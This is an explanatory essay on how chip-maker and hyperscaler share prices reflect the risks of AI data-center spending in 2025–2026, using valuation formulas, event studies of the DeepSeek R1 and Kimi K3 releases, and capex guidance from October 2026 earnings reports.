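# What Stock Markets Reveal About the Risk of the AI Buildout

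## What a share price can say about AI spending

The AI buildout is the work of building data centers for artificial intelligence and equipping them with the chips, power and networks they need. Investors, journalists and central banks often treat the share prices of the companies involved as a measure of the market's confidence that the spending will pay off. A common choice is the PHLX Semiconductor Index, or SOX, which tracks large U.S.-listed chip companies. On November 30, 2026, the index closed at 9,438.71. That was 33% above its level at the end of 2025 and 35.5% below its record close of June 22, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

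The index more than doubled between New Year and June before it fell. By November, somebody who had bought at New Year was still 33% ahead, while somebody who had bought at the June record was down 35.5% and needed a 55% gain to break even. A headline about rising confidence in AI could cite the first figure, and one about collapsing confidence could cite the second. What either figure implies about AI spending depends on who pays whom in the buildout and on what makes share prices move.

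### Who pays whom

Businesses and private users pay for AI services, and much of that money goes to AI labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The labs develop the models and rent computing to run them from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center owners, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The hyperscalers buy processors from companies such as Nvidia, memory from companies such as Micron, and power and cooling equipment from industrial firms. Labs and hyperscalers are thus the buyers of AI infrastructure, and the companies that make the hardware are its suppliers.

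Some commitments in this chain are more binding than others. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it disclosed that it owed three hyperscalers at least $276 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it used the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) put Google's part at $121.3 billion, Amazon's at $110.0 billion and Microsoft's at $44.9 billion. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out. A drop in demand would therefore reduce Anthropic's margins first and might not affect chip orders until much later. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also says that hyperscalers invest in AI labs, which then spend the capital mostly on computing from the same hyperscalers. To that extent, a chip maker's full order book is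 good evidence of what hyperscalers are willing to finance, but weaker evidence of what customers will pay for.

Investors watch chip shares most closely because chip makers' revenue depends most directly on AI spending. A hyperscaler's share price also reflects its other businesses, such as advertising, online shopping or office software. A large part of Nvidia's revenue comes from the hyperscalers' capital spending (capex), the money they put into long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, and Nvidia is paid before the data centers earn anything. International Business Times' *NVIDIA's Record Quarter Confirms Chipmakers Are Winning the AI Boom* (2026) reported quarterly sales of $96.2 billion for the company.

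Chip makers depend on the growth of that spending as well as its level. In July 2026 the bank UBS expected hyperscalers' capital spending to rise 76% that year to $673 billion, then 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028 (Masoni 2026, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). Spending would keep rising under that forecast, but the yearly increase would shrink from about $290 billion in 2026 to about $170 billion in 2027 and about $50 billion in 2028. A supplier whose share price assumes fast growth could then disappoint its shareholders even with record sales.

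The chip index covers only part of the supply side. Under the rules in Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index* (2026), it holds the 30 largest US-listed companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment, and gives larger companies more weight, up to a cap. At each quarterly rebalancing, the three largest may make up at most 12%, 10% and 8% of the index, and any other company at most 4%. The index can therefore hide large differences between companies. Nvidia lost 25% in November 2026 while Broadcom, another large chip maker, lost less than 1%, and at a weight of 12% Nvidia's fall would lower the index by only about 3%. The index also excludes makers of cooling and electrical equipment, and may count a foreign company at less than its full global value. It measures prices alone, without dividends, as EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*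 (2026) notes.

### Price as discounted cash flow

A share is a claim on the cash that a company will pay its owners in the future. Investors value a dollar next year less than a dollar today, and an uncertain dollar less than a safe one, so they discount future payments. *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel economics prize, sets out the standard result that a share's price equals the expected discounted value of its future dividends. The discount rate is called the required return because it is the yearly return investors demand for holding the share. It consists of the interest rate on safe bonds plus a premium for risk.

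The calculation becomes short if dividends grow at a constant rate for ever. Let D be next year's dividend, g its yearly growth and r the required return, with r larger than g. Then

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = D/(r − g)

The Gordon formula sets a share's price at D/(r − g), where D is next year's dividend, r is the return investors require and g is the dividend's expected growth rate. If D = $4, r = 9% and g = 5%, the price is 4/0.04, or $100. If government bond yields rise and investors require 9.5% instead, the price falls to 4/0.045, or about $89. The price falls by the same amount if the required return stays at 9% but investors lower their growth forecast to 4.5% after hearing that hyperscalers plan fewer data centers. Somebody who sees only the 11% fall cannot tell which change caused it, and only the lower growth forecast has anything to do with AI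 spending.

Small revisions can move share prices a lot. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports the chip index's loss on December 4, 2026. The share in this example would fall by the same percentage if the gap between r and g widened by little more than a quarter of a percentage point. Shares with faster expected growth are even more sensitive. A share with a dividend of $2 and growth of 7% also costs $100 at a required return of 9%, but the same half-point revision lowers its price to $80. A single bad year matters much less. If the company in the original example skipped next year's dividend and paid all later ones as planned, its price would fall by less than $4.

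No chip maker grows at a constant rate for ever, so analysts use longer models in which fast growth fades over some years, but the same ambiguity remains. Research on past price moves helps somewhat. In *Presidential Address*, Cochrane (2011) concluded that for the stock market as a whole, all variation in the ratio of prices to dividends seems to correspond to changes in discount rates, and none of it to changes in expected cash flows. Studies of single companies attribute much more of the variation to expected profits. An index of 30 companies that share many customers falls between a single company and a whole market, so neither finding establishes what moved it in 2026.

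Share prices also move when investors are forced to trade. A fund that reaches a borrowing or risk limit has to sell shares whatever it thinks of the company's prospects, which lowers the price until other investors find the shares cheap enough to buy. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that one dollar put into the stock market raises its total value by about five dollars. In Chicago Booth's *Why Are Financial Markets So Volatile?*, Koijen attributes this to mandates that restrict a large fraction of the market. For example, a fund that must keep a fixed share of its money in stocks has little freedom to buy more when they look cheap. The effect is smaller for a single company, on the order of one dollar of market value for each dollar of purchases, according to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021).

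Forced selling appears in the Gordon formula as a rise in r. The buyer gets the same expected dividends for less money and so can expect a higher return, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Chip shares were vulnerable to forced selling in 2026. In Bank of America's July survey of fund managers, which Masoni cites, 82% called semiconductors the most crowded trade, and none reported a bet against the sector.

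### Why only surprises should count

When traders see a sign that a company's future value will be high, and the share price does not yet reflect it, they buy and bid the price up until it does, as Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains. The price then reflects what investors already know, so only the difference between the news and what they expected should move it. If investors expect a hyperscaler to announce capital spending of $200 billion for the coming year, twice the previous figure, and it does, chip shares should not react. If they had expected $210 billion, the same announcement should make chip shares fall, even though the spending would be a record.

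The evidence for this is fairly good over short periods. A 1986 study by Asquith and Mullins, reproduced by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, looked at 88 US companies that announced they would start paying dividends. Their shares rose by about 5% around the announcement, after allowing for the market as a whole, and showed no significant abnormal movement in the days before or after. One exception is that after earnings reports, prices tend to keep drifting for some time in the direction of the surprise.

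The principle is hard to apply because nobody can observe directly what investors expected. Journalists usually compare an announcement with the average of published analyst forecasts. But Madeleine Ronner, a portfolio manager at the fund company DWS, told Masoni in July 2026 that professional investors' own forecasts of spending in 2027 were well above the analysts' figures. A hyperscaler could therefore spend more than analysts forecast and still disappoint chip shareholders.

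### The joint hypothesis problem

Price movements over years are harder to explain by news about dividends than movements over days. In 1981 the economist Robert Shiller compared US share prices since 1871 with the dividends that companies later paid, discounted at a constant rate. If prices were rational forecasts of those discounted dividends, they should have varied less than the dividends did, but they varied far more. So either the return that investors require changes a good deal over time, or investors make large mistakes.

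It is difficult to find out which. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1991) describes the obstacle as the joint hypothesis problem. To test whether a price is right, a researcher needs a model of what the right price would be, so the test is also a test of the model. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives the example of a company that has far exceeded its earnings target. Deciding whether its share price should double or triple requires a model, and the answer is only as good as that model.

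Suppose an analyst uses the numbers above to calculate a fair value of $100 with a required return of 9%, sees the share trading at $133, and declares it a third too expensive. At a required return of 8%, the formula gives 4/0.03, or $133, and the share is priced exactly right. The analyst has tested the price and the 9% together, so the result cannot show which is wrong. Fama concluded that irrational bubbles in share prices are "indistinguishable" from rational changes in expected returns.

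A later recovery would not show whether forced selling or a temporary rise in the required return had caused the fall, because prices tend to recover when either ends. Price changes over a day or two are more informative, since the required return usually has little time to change, so Fama regarded studies of price reactions to dated news as the most direct evidence on whether markets absorb information. The chip index's fall between June and November 2026 took more than five months, long enough for growth forecasts, interest rates and investors' appetite for risk all to have changed.

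### Buyers compared with suppliers

Comparing the shares of buyers and suppliers removes some of the ambiguity. A rise in interest rates or a broad stock sell-off should lower both. A change in planned capital spending affects them differently, because the same dollar is a cost to the hyperscaler and revenue to the chip maker. Their shares can rise or fall in four combinations. Each suggests a reading but doesn't prove it, and the last column of the table gives a rival explanation.

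| Suppliers' shares | Buyers' shares | Suggested reading | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | The spending will happen and will pay | Interest rates fell |
| Rise | Fall or lag | The spending will happen but will not pay the buyers | Bad news in the buyers' other businesses |
| Fall | Rise | Buyers will spend less, and investors welcome the restraint | Funds moved money out of a crowded chip trade |
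| Fall | Fall | Investors doubt the demand for AI itself | Interest rates rose, or funds sold shares of all kinds |

For much of the two years to mid-2026, suppliers' shares gained more than buyers'. At the end of August, International Business Times reported gains of 220% for Micron and 185% for Marvell, a maker of networking chips, compared with 4% for a fund that holds the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies. The fund is a rough measure of buyers because it includes Nvidia, a supplier, and Apple and Tesla, which are not hyperscalers. But their inclusion can't explain such a wide gap.

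*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) offers a reason why spending might go ahead without paying. Part of hyperscalers' capital spending is defensive: a company that does not invest may lose business customers and its partnerships with AI labs. Such spending can be sensible and still destroy value. For it to pay, the paper requires that in each year

AI revenue ≥ capital spending/L + operating costs + r × K

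where L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K is the capital invested and r is here the company's cost of capital, which depends on the return its shareholders and lenders require. Consider an invented data center that costs $10 billion, lasts five years and costs $1 billion a year to run. At a cost of capital of 9% it must bring in $2 billion + $1 billion + $0.9 billion, or $3.9 billion a year. If the chips become obsolete after four years, the figure rises to $4.4 billion. The chip maker keeps its payment in both cases, at least until the hyperscaler decides against building the next one.

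The pattern reversed on Monday, September 14, 2026. Over the weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for stronger safety measures and even a slowdown in developing AI models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported him. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the chip index fell almost 6% that morning, while Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, argued that if progress slowed, hyperscalers could stop building and "just digest what they have". Their existing data centers would keep earning, their capital spending would fall, and their cash flow would rise, much as Amazon's did when it cut back warehouse construction after the pandemic.

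That same morning oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. A higher required return could well explain a fall in chip shares, and by the arithmetic above it would hit the fastest-growing companies hardest. It does not readily explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose, so the comparison modestly favors Luria's account. But Luria himself doubted that the labs were really slowing down. Some fund managers had also been selling chip shares and buying hyperscalers since at least July, when Masoni described the trade, and more of that switching would have produced the same split.

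Amazon fits the pattern least well. It is one of the largest buyers, yet its shares fell about 1.6% that morning. Amazon also sells Anthropic chips of its own design, rents it computing power and owns a stake in it. A slowdown in AI development would reduce Amazon's construction spending but hurt those other interests, and its share price reflects only the net effect.

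## DeepSeek and Kimi: how chip shares reacted to two Chinese models

Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% on January 27, 2025. The company lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Most commentators blamed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that had released its R1 model a week earlier. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model at a small fraction of the price. In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model, and chip shares fell again.

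In both cases, chip shares moved sharply within days of news with a known date. Economists typically use an event study in such cases to try to separate the effect of the news from everything else that moved the shares.

### How an event study works

The method relies on share prices absorbing news at once, an assumption that MacKinlay (1997) spelled out. The researcher first chooses an event window, the days over which to measure the reaction. It should include the day on which the market first learns the news, and Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, advise keeping it as short as possible. A short window misses part of the reaction if news leaks early or investors digest it slowly, but a long window also captures reactions to unrelated news.

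The next step is to estimate what the share would have done without the news. The researcher takes an earlier period, often about 250 trading days, and fits a line through the share's daily returns and the market's:

R = α + β × M + ε

Here R is the share's return on a given day, M is the market's return, α is the share's average drift, β is its sensitivity to the market and ε is the part that the market does not explain. The earlier period must end before the event window begins. EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* explains that the event would otherwise distort the estimate of normal behavior.

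The abnormal return is what remains after subtracting the expected return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

Finally, the researcher compares the abnormal return with the usual size of ε. Researchers commonly treat an abnormal return as more than chance if its size is at least about twice the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns.

For January 27, 2025, R is −17.0% and M, the return of the S&P 500, is −1.5%. If we assume that Nvidia's β was 2, meaning that its shares tended to move twice as much as the market, and ignore α, which is tiny over one day, the expected return is −3.0% and the abnormal return is −14.0%. Changing β makes little difference, since the abnormal return is −14.75% with a β of 1.5 and −13.25% with a β of 2.5. If we also assume that the standard deviation of Nvidia's daily abnormal returns was 3%, the abnormal return that day was 4.7 standard deviations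 below zero.

The usual test isn't very reliable for one company and one event. Gelbach, Helland and Klick (2013), in *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies*, checked it against US share data from 2000 to 2007 and found that it did poorly at both avoiding false alarms and detecting real effects. They recommend ranking the abnormal return among the company's earlier ones instead. The choice of method makes little difference for a fall as large as Nvidia's. The chip index's fall on the same day was its largest since March 2020, so it would be extreme on any ranking.

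A bigger problem is that the benchmark includes Nvidia itself. Nvidia made up 6.8% of the S&P 500, and *Nvidia Almost Single-Handedly Takes Down the S&P 500* (2025) calculated that its shares alone caused 1.2 percentage points of the index's 1.5% fall. Without Nvidia and Broadcom, the index would have ended the day almost unchanged. The Milwaukee Independent reported that most US shares rose. The "market move" in the example is therefore largely the event itself, and subtracting twice that move removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. If the benchmark is instead the rest of the market, which barely moved, nearly all of Nvidia's 17% fall counts as abnormal.

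Something unusual clearly happened to Nvidia that Monday, but the calculation doesn't show what it was. In a study of hundreds of companies with different event dates, unrelated news tends to average out. Brav and Heaton's *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* warns that this doesn't happen in a study of one company. It adds that single-company studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. One reason is that a modest effect passes the test only when other news happens to push the price in the same direction.

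### Two similar falls with different victims

Taboga (2026) compared the two episodes for the Bank of Italy in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. The paper measures the reaction to R1 over one trading day, from the close on Friday, January 24, 2025, to the close on Monday, January 27, and the reaction to Kimi K3 over two, from July 15 to July 17, 2026.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
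|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Chip index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |

These price changes are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. Taboga stresses that other news came out during both windows. Companies were reporting earnings each time, and in July 2026 chip shares were also falling for other reasons and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga does not treat the falls even as upper limits on what the models caused, since good news on the same days could have hidden a larger effect.

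The July evidence for Nvidia is weak, as the worked example shows. With the same assumed β of 2, the expected return over the two days was −3.0%, which leaves an abnormal return of −1.6%. The standard deviation of two-day abnormal returns would be about 4.2%, so a 1.6% move is ordinary noise. Even Nvidia's full 4.6% fall is only slightly more than one standard deviation.

The chip index's July fall also began before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, so the model can't explain all of it. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article, put the index's loss for the week at about 10%. If the index fell 5.8% after the close on July 15, it had already lost between 4% and 5% earlier that week. The week's loss was part of a longer decline in chip shares that month.

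### Less computing, or one more supplier

Taboga interprets the two releases as different kinds of news. R1 came with striking claims about cost. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1-preview. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, compared with the Stanford AI Index's estimates of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. If labs could build and run leading models this cheaply, analysts' forecasts of chip sales and capital spending were too high.

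The losses on January 27 fit this reading rather well. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) reported falls of 28% for the power producer Vistra, 21.5% for the turbine maker GE Vernova and 20.8% for Constellation Energy, which runs nuclear plants. None of them sells AI models, so stronger competition among AI labs would give investors no obvious reason to sell their shares. Their shares had risen because investors expected data centers to need a lot of electricity. Meta, which buys chips and would benefit from cheaper AI, gained 1.9%, but Alphabet and Microsoft, which are also large buyers, fell.

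*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) supports the same conclusion with data from many companies. Zhao measured abnormal returns from January 21 to 28, adjusting for the market and for companies' size and valuation. AI providers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on average. Among 3,474 other US companies, those that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls in the previous two years did 1.2% better than those that had not, as one would expect if R1 made AI cheaper for its users. But any other news during those six trading days that favored companies with an interest in AI could also have produced this gap. Zhao checked one possibility, tariff news, by repeating the test with companies that had talked about tariffs, and found no effect.

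Cost was a much smaller part of the news about Kimi K3. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of output, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more than twice that of some slightly weaker models. Kimi K3 also used many tokens to reach an answer. Running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but almost four times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5. Taboga therefore concludes that the news was that one more credible supplier had entered the market at roughly existing prices. This would explain why shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, Chinese labs that depend on selling models much like Kimi K3, fell so much. Shares in Alibaba, which also develops AI models but has other large businesses, hardly moved.

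The contrast has two problems. Zhipu AI and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so we can't know whether R1 would have hit them just as hard. And a new supplier of models needs chips too, so its arrival alone is not a reason to sell chip makers. Either the other July news explains the 5.8% fall in the chip index, or some investors did think Kimi K3 would reduce the need for computing.

InternetUA described investors as worried that cheaper Chinese models would lower demand for expensive processors, and ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) mentioned fears of overcapacity in AI infrastructure. But ChinaTechNews also reported that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp., China's largest chip manufacturer, rose as much as 5.4% in Shanghai the following Monday because investors expected competition among AI developers to increase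 infrastructure spending. *中國 AI 模型嚇壞華爾街* (2026), from Taiwan's TechNews, carried a similar argument that Wall Street had misunderstood the Kimi release and that it was good for chip makers.

### Why prices moved a week late

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, when US markets were closed for a holiday, so the event window would normally open on January 21. But AI shares rallied on January 22, after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure. DeepSeek had already published the cost figure in late December with V3, the base model for R1, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025). An event study with a short window around either release would have missed the fall in chip shares.

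The simplest explanation is that most investors hadn't noticed. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that R1 drew immediate attention among machine-learning specialists, but public attention peaked only on January 27, after DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US app store. Over the preceding weekend, investors also circulated a 12,000-word post by the blogger Jeffrey Emanuel that argued for betting against Nvidia. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarizes a MarketWatch article, Emanuel saw 35 people reading the post the day after he published it. Then two well-known technology investors, with more than four million followers between them, shared it.

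Emanuel had other arguments against Nvidia besides DeepSeek. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) called his case far more complex than the idea that one Chinese lab had disrupted the industry. If his post helped to start the selling, then part of Nvidia's 17% fall was a reaction to those other arguments rather than to R1.

Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* argued that Wall Street would not have taken a week to react to R1, and that traders had more likely received a tip about tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later that Monday. Chip shares did not fall again after the announcement, as they might have if it had surprised traders. The newsletter admitted that it had no proof. Tariffs on Taiwanese chips also do not explain why a Texas power producer lost 28% that day, or why Apple, which relies on Taiwanese factories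 for its processors, gained 3.3%.

The delay still weakens the inference. Investors took a month to react to a public cost figure, so calm prices in the days after a technical advance are poor evidence that the advance doesn't matter. Some of the selling on January 27 may also have come from people who had no view on computing demand but expected others to sell. And because the reaction came late, researchers had to choose the window after seeing when the fall happened, which almost guarantees a large result. This objection applies less to Zhao's window, which starts on the first trading day after the release and includes both the Stargate rally and part of the later recovery.

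R1 was not the only cheap Chinese model released at the time. Mercer and colleagues list Kimi k1.5, an earlier Moonshot model that came out on the same day as R1 and had similar reported reasoning scores. Two days later, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, released a model reportedly 50 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-4o. An event study cannot separate investors' reaction to R1 from their reaction to the broader evidence that Chinese labs had caught up.

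### What happened to demand for chips

Nvidia's sales kept growing, when they should have suffered if AI was going to need much less computing than planned. Taboga puts the company's revenue at $44 billion for the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion a year later, up 86%, and it rose again the next quarter. UBS's forecast that hyperscalers would spend 76% more in 2026 suggests that they did not cut back either. On the day of the fall, Morningstar strategist Brian Colello had doubted that cloud companies would pause their plans, and he left his estimate of Nvidia's fair value unchanged at $130 a share.

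Share prices began to recover almost immediately. Nvidia was up more than 6% by the next afternoon (McKenna, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff*), but still about 12% below Friday's close. The S&P 500 regained more than half of its loss that day (AP, 2025, *Stock market today*). US technology shares soon resumed their rise when OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced large new investments, and the chip index was at a record high by June 2026.

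The usual explanation for this is the Jevons effect. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Understanding AI made the same argument about AI the day after Nvidia's fall. The cost of computing had dropped for sixty years while Intel and Nvidia grew. It argued that people would likewise generate many more tokens once tokens became cheaper, partly because reasoning models give better answers when they generate more tokens.

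Whether total computing rises depends on how strongly use responds to price. Let c be the computing that one task needs, and suppose that the price of a task falls in proportion to c. If e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use grows for each 1% fall in price when changes are small, then

number of tasks ∝ c^(−e), so total computing ∝ c^(1−e)

Total computing grows after an efficiency gain only if the elasticity, e, is greater than 1. Suppose a new method cuts the computing per task by 90%. With an elasticity of 1.2, people run about 16 times as many tasks, and total computing rises by 58%. With an elasticity of 0.8, they still run about six times as many tasks, but total computing falls by 37%. Demand for chips can therefore fall even while AI use grows rapidly.

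Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of AI models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to the closed models of the four leading US labs fell from 64% to 23%, but their traffic still grew almost fortyfold. These figures count tokens, not the computing needed to process them. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, which uses OpenRouter data, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate that the marketplace handles about 2% of the world's token use. They think it probably overrepresents developers and sophisticated users.

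Nvidia's revenue is better evidence, since it measures spending on chips directly. Taboga calls its growth the Jevons paradox in practice, but the figures show only that chip sales kept growing despite efficiency gains, not that the gains caused the growth. Over the same period, AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, multiplied the tokens each job required. Hyperscalers also had defensive reasons to build. Actual sales figures cannot settle whether chip sales would have grown even faster without R1's methods.

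The argument has another limit for owners of chip shares, because it concerns how much computing people use in the long run, while a chip maker's value also depends on its prices, its margins and when customers order. A hyperscaler that suddenly needs half as many processors per task may stop ordering for a year while demand catches up, even if it eventually buys more than it had planned.

Within days of Kimi K3's release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Moonshot is only one company, and US export controls limit its access to advanced chips, but its shortage is some evidence against the fear that such models would leave data centers idle.

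### A wrong forecast or a reasonable response

Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 lost money if they stayed out, but selling was not necessarily a mistake. A share price reflects several possible futures, so a fall can be reasonable even if the feared outcome never happens.

Suppose Nvidia's shares were worth $100 if demand for computing grew as planned, and $40 if AI turned out to need far less. An investor who gave the bad outcome a 5% chance would pay $97. For the price to fall by 17%, to about $80.50, the investor would have to raise that chance to about 32%. The investor would still think demand was about twice as likely to hold up as not. If it then did, the price would climb to $100 and the sell-off would look like a mistake, even though the investor's odds might have been right.

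So the later sales figures cannot settle whether the selling was justified, which is better judged by what investors could have known at the time. They had a real efficiency gain to worry about. Understanding AI compared V3's 2.8 million hours of processor time with roughly 30 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was not obviously better. But the famous $5.6 million was only the estimated cost of renting processors for the training run, at $2 an hour. It left out earlier research and experiments, and it was not comparable to the hyperscalers' capital spending, which includes building data centers to serve millions of users. The quick partial rebound on Tuesday also suggests that some of the selling went too far, although buyers may have learned something new by then.

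Testing whether investors systematically overreact to such releases would require many of them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 model releases, including 23 of open-weight models, which, like R1, anyone can download and run. Shares of US technology companies closely tied to AI may have done worse around the open releases than around the closed ones, but the results were too noisy to be very confident of this.

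## Earnings days: how investors judge higher capital spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta report their results every three months, usually after the US market closes, and update their spending plans at the same time. This gives researchers regular news about AI spending itself, released at a known hour, which they lacked with DeepSeek. But the reports also contain news about sales, profits, taxes and lawsuits, and the next day's share price reflects all of it.

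### The size of the plans

The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion by the end of October, an increase of more than 75%.

| | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of July | As of October | Spent July to September |
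|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn | $45.2bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn | over $210bn |

Totals from different sources rarely match because companies and analysts define capital spending differently. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) explained that a July estimate of nearly $800 billion for 2026, by the data company FactSet, included finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat like purchases) and customer prepayments.

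The spending has used up most of the companies' free cash flow, which is the cash from their operations minus capital spending. Fitzgerald calculated that the four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. In the third quarter, Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion, while Microsoft still had about $18.6 billion. Alphabet's shortfall came partly from building data centers, but it also paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for the AI chip systems it sells.

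### What a fall on higher guidance implies

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion adds $10 billion to its spending plan, and its shares fall 10% the next day, a loss of $150 billion. Even if shareholders thought the extra spending would earn nothing, the company should have lost only $10 billion, or less than 1% of its value, so the other $140 billion must have another cause.

Investors may have taken the increase as a sign of more spending in later years. But even if the company wasted an extra $10 billion every year forever, the loss at a required return of 9% would be $111 billion (10/0.09), which is still too small. For the loss to reach $150 billion, the yearly waste would also have to grow by about 2.3% a year, and few investors can have expected that.

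A lower opinion of all the company's AI spending explains the fall more easily. Let I be the present value of everything the company plans to spend, and v the present value of the cash that each dollar of spending brings in. The program is then worth I × (v − 1), and for small changes

change in value ≈ (v − 1) × change in I + I × change in v

If the company planned to spend $140 billion a year for five years, I is about $545 billion at a 9% required return. A drop in v from $1.20 to about $0.92 then removes $150 billion of value. The extra $10 billion barely affects this calculation, though it may have prompted investors to reconsider the rest of the planned spending.

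A delay also lowers v, even if no project fails. A $10 billion payment is worth $7.7 billion today if it arrives in three years and $6.0 billion if it arrives in six. Meta told investors in October 2026 that its AI projects would take longer to pay off than its core business, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026).

Meta's results of October 2025 closely resemble the invented case. The company raised its spending plan for that year from $66–72 billion to $70–72 billion, which moved the midpoint by only $2 billion, and its shares slid even though revenue had grown 26%. KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reported that analysts expected $97 billion for 2026. That figure must refer to capital spending, since Meta's total costs were already running above $120 billion a year. Twelve months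 later, the plan for 2026 stood at $135–145 billion. Investors who sold because they expected spending to rise much further were right that it would, whether or not it proves profitable. The quarter's tax charge, which took 87% of Meta's pre-tax profit, gave investors another reason to sell.

### Four reports in October 2026

| Results | Plan for 2026 | Growth from a year earlier | Revenue and profit against forecasts | Company's shares | Chip shares the next day |
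|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Oct. 21 | Low end raised by $5bn | Revenue +26% | Revenue above, profit below | −7% the next day | Chip index −6.7% |
| Alphabet, Oct. 28 | Unchanged | Cloud +103%, search +12% | Both below | −12.6% the next day | KLA +5.5%, Marvell −13% |
| Microsoft, Oct. 28 | Lowered by $5bn | Azure cloud +48% | Both above | About +4% after hours, slightly down the next day | Same day as Alphabet |
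| Amazon, Oct. 29 | Unchanged | Advertising +12% | Both below | About −7% after hours | Technology shares fell further |

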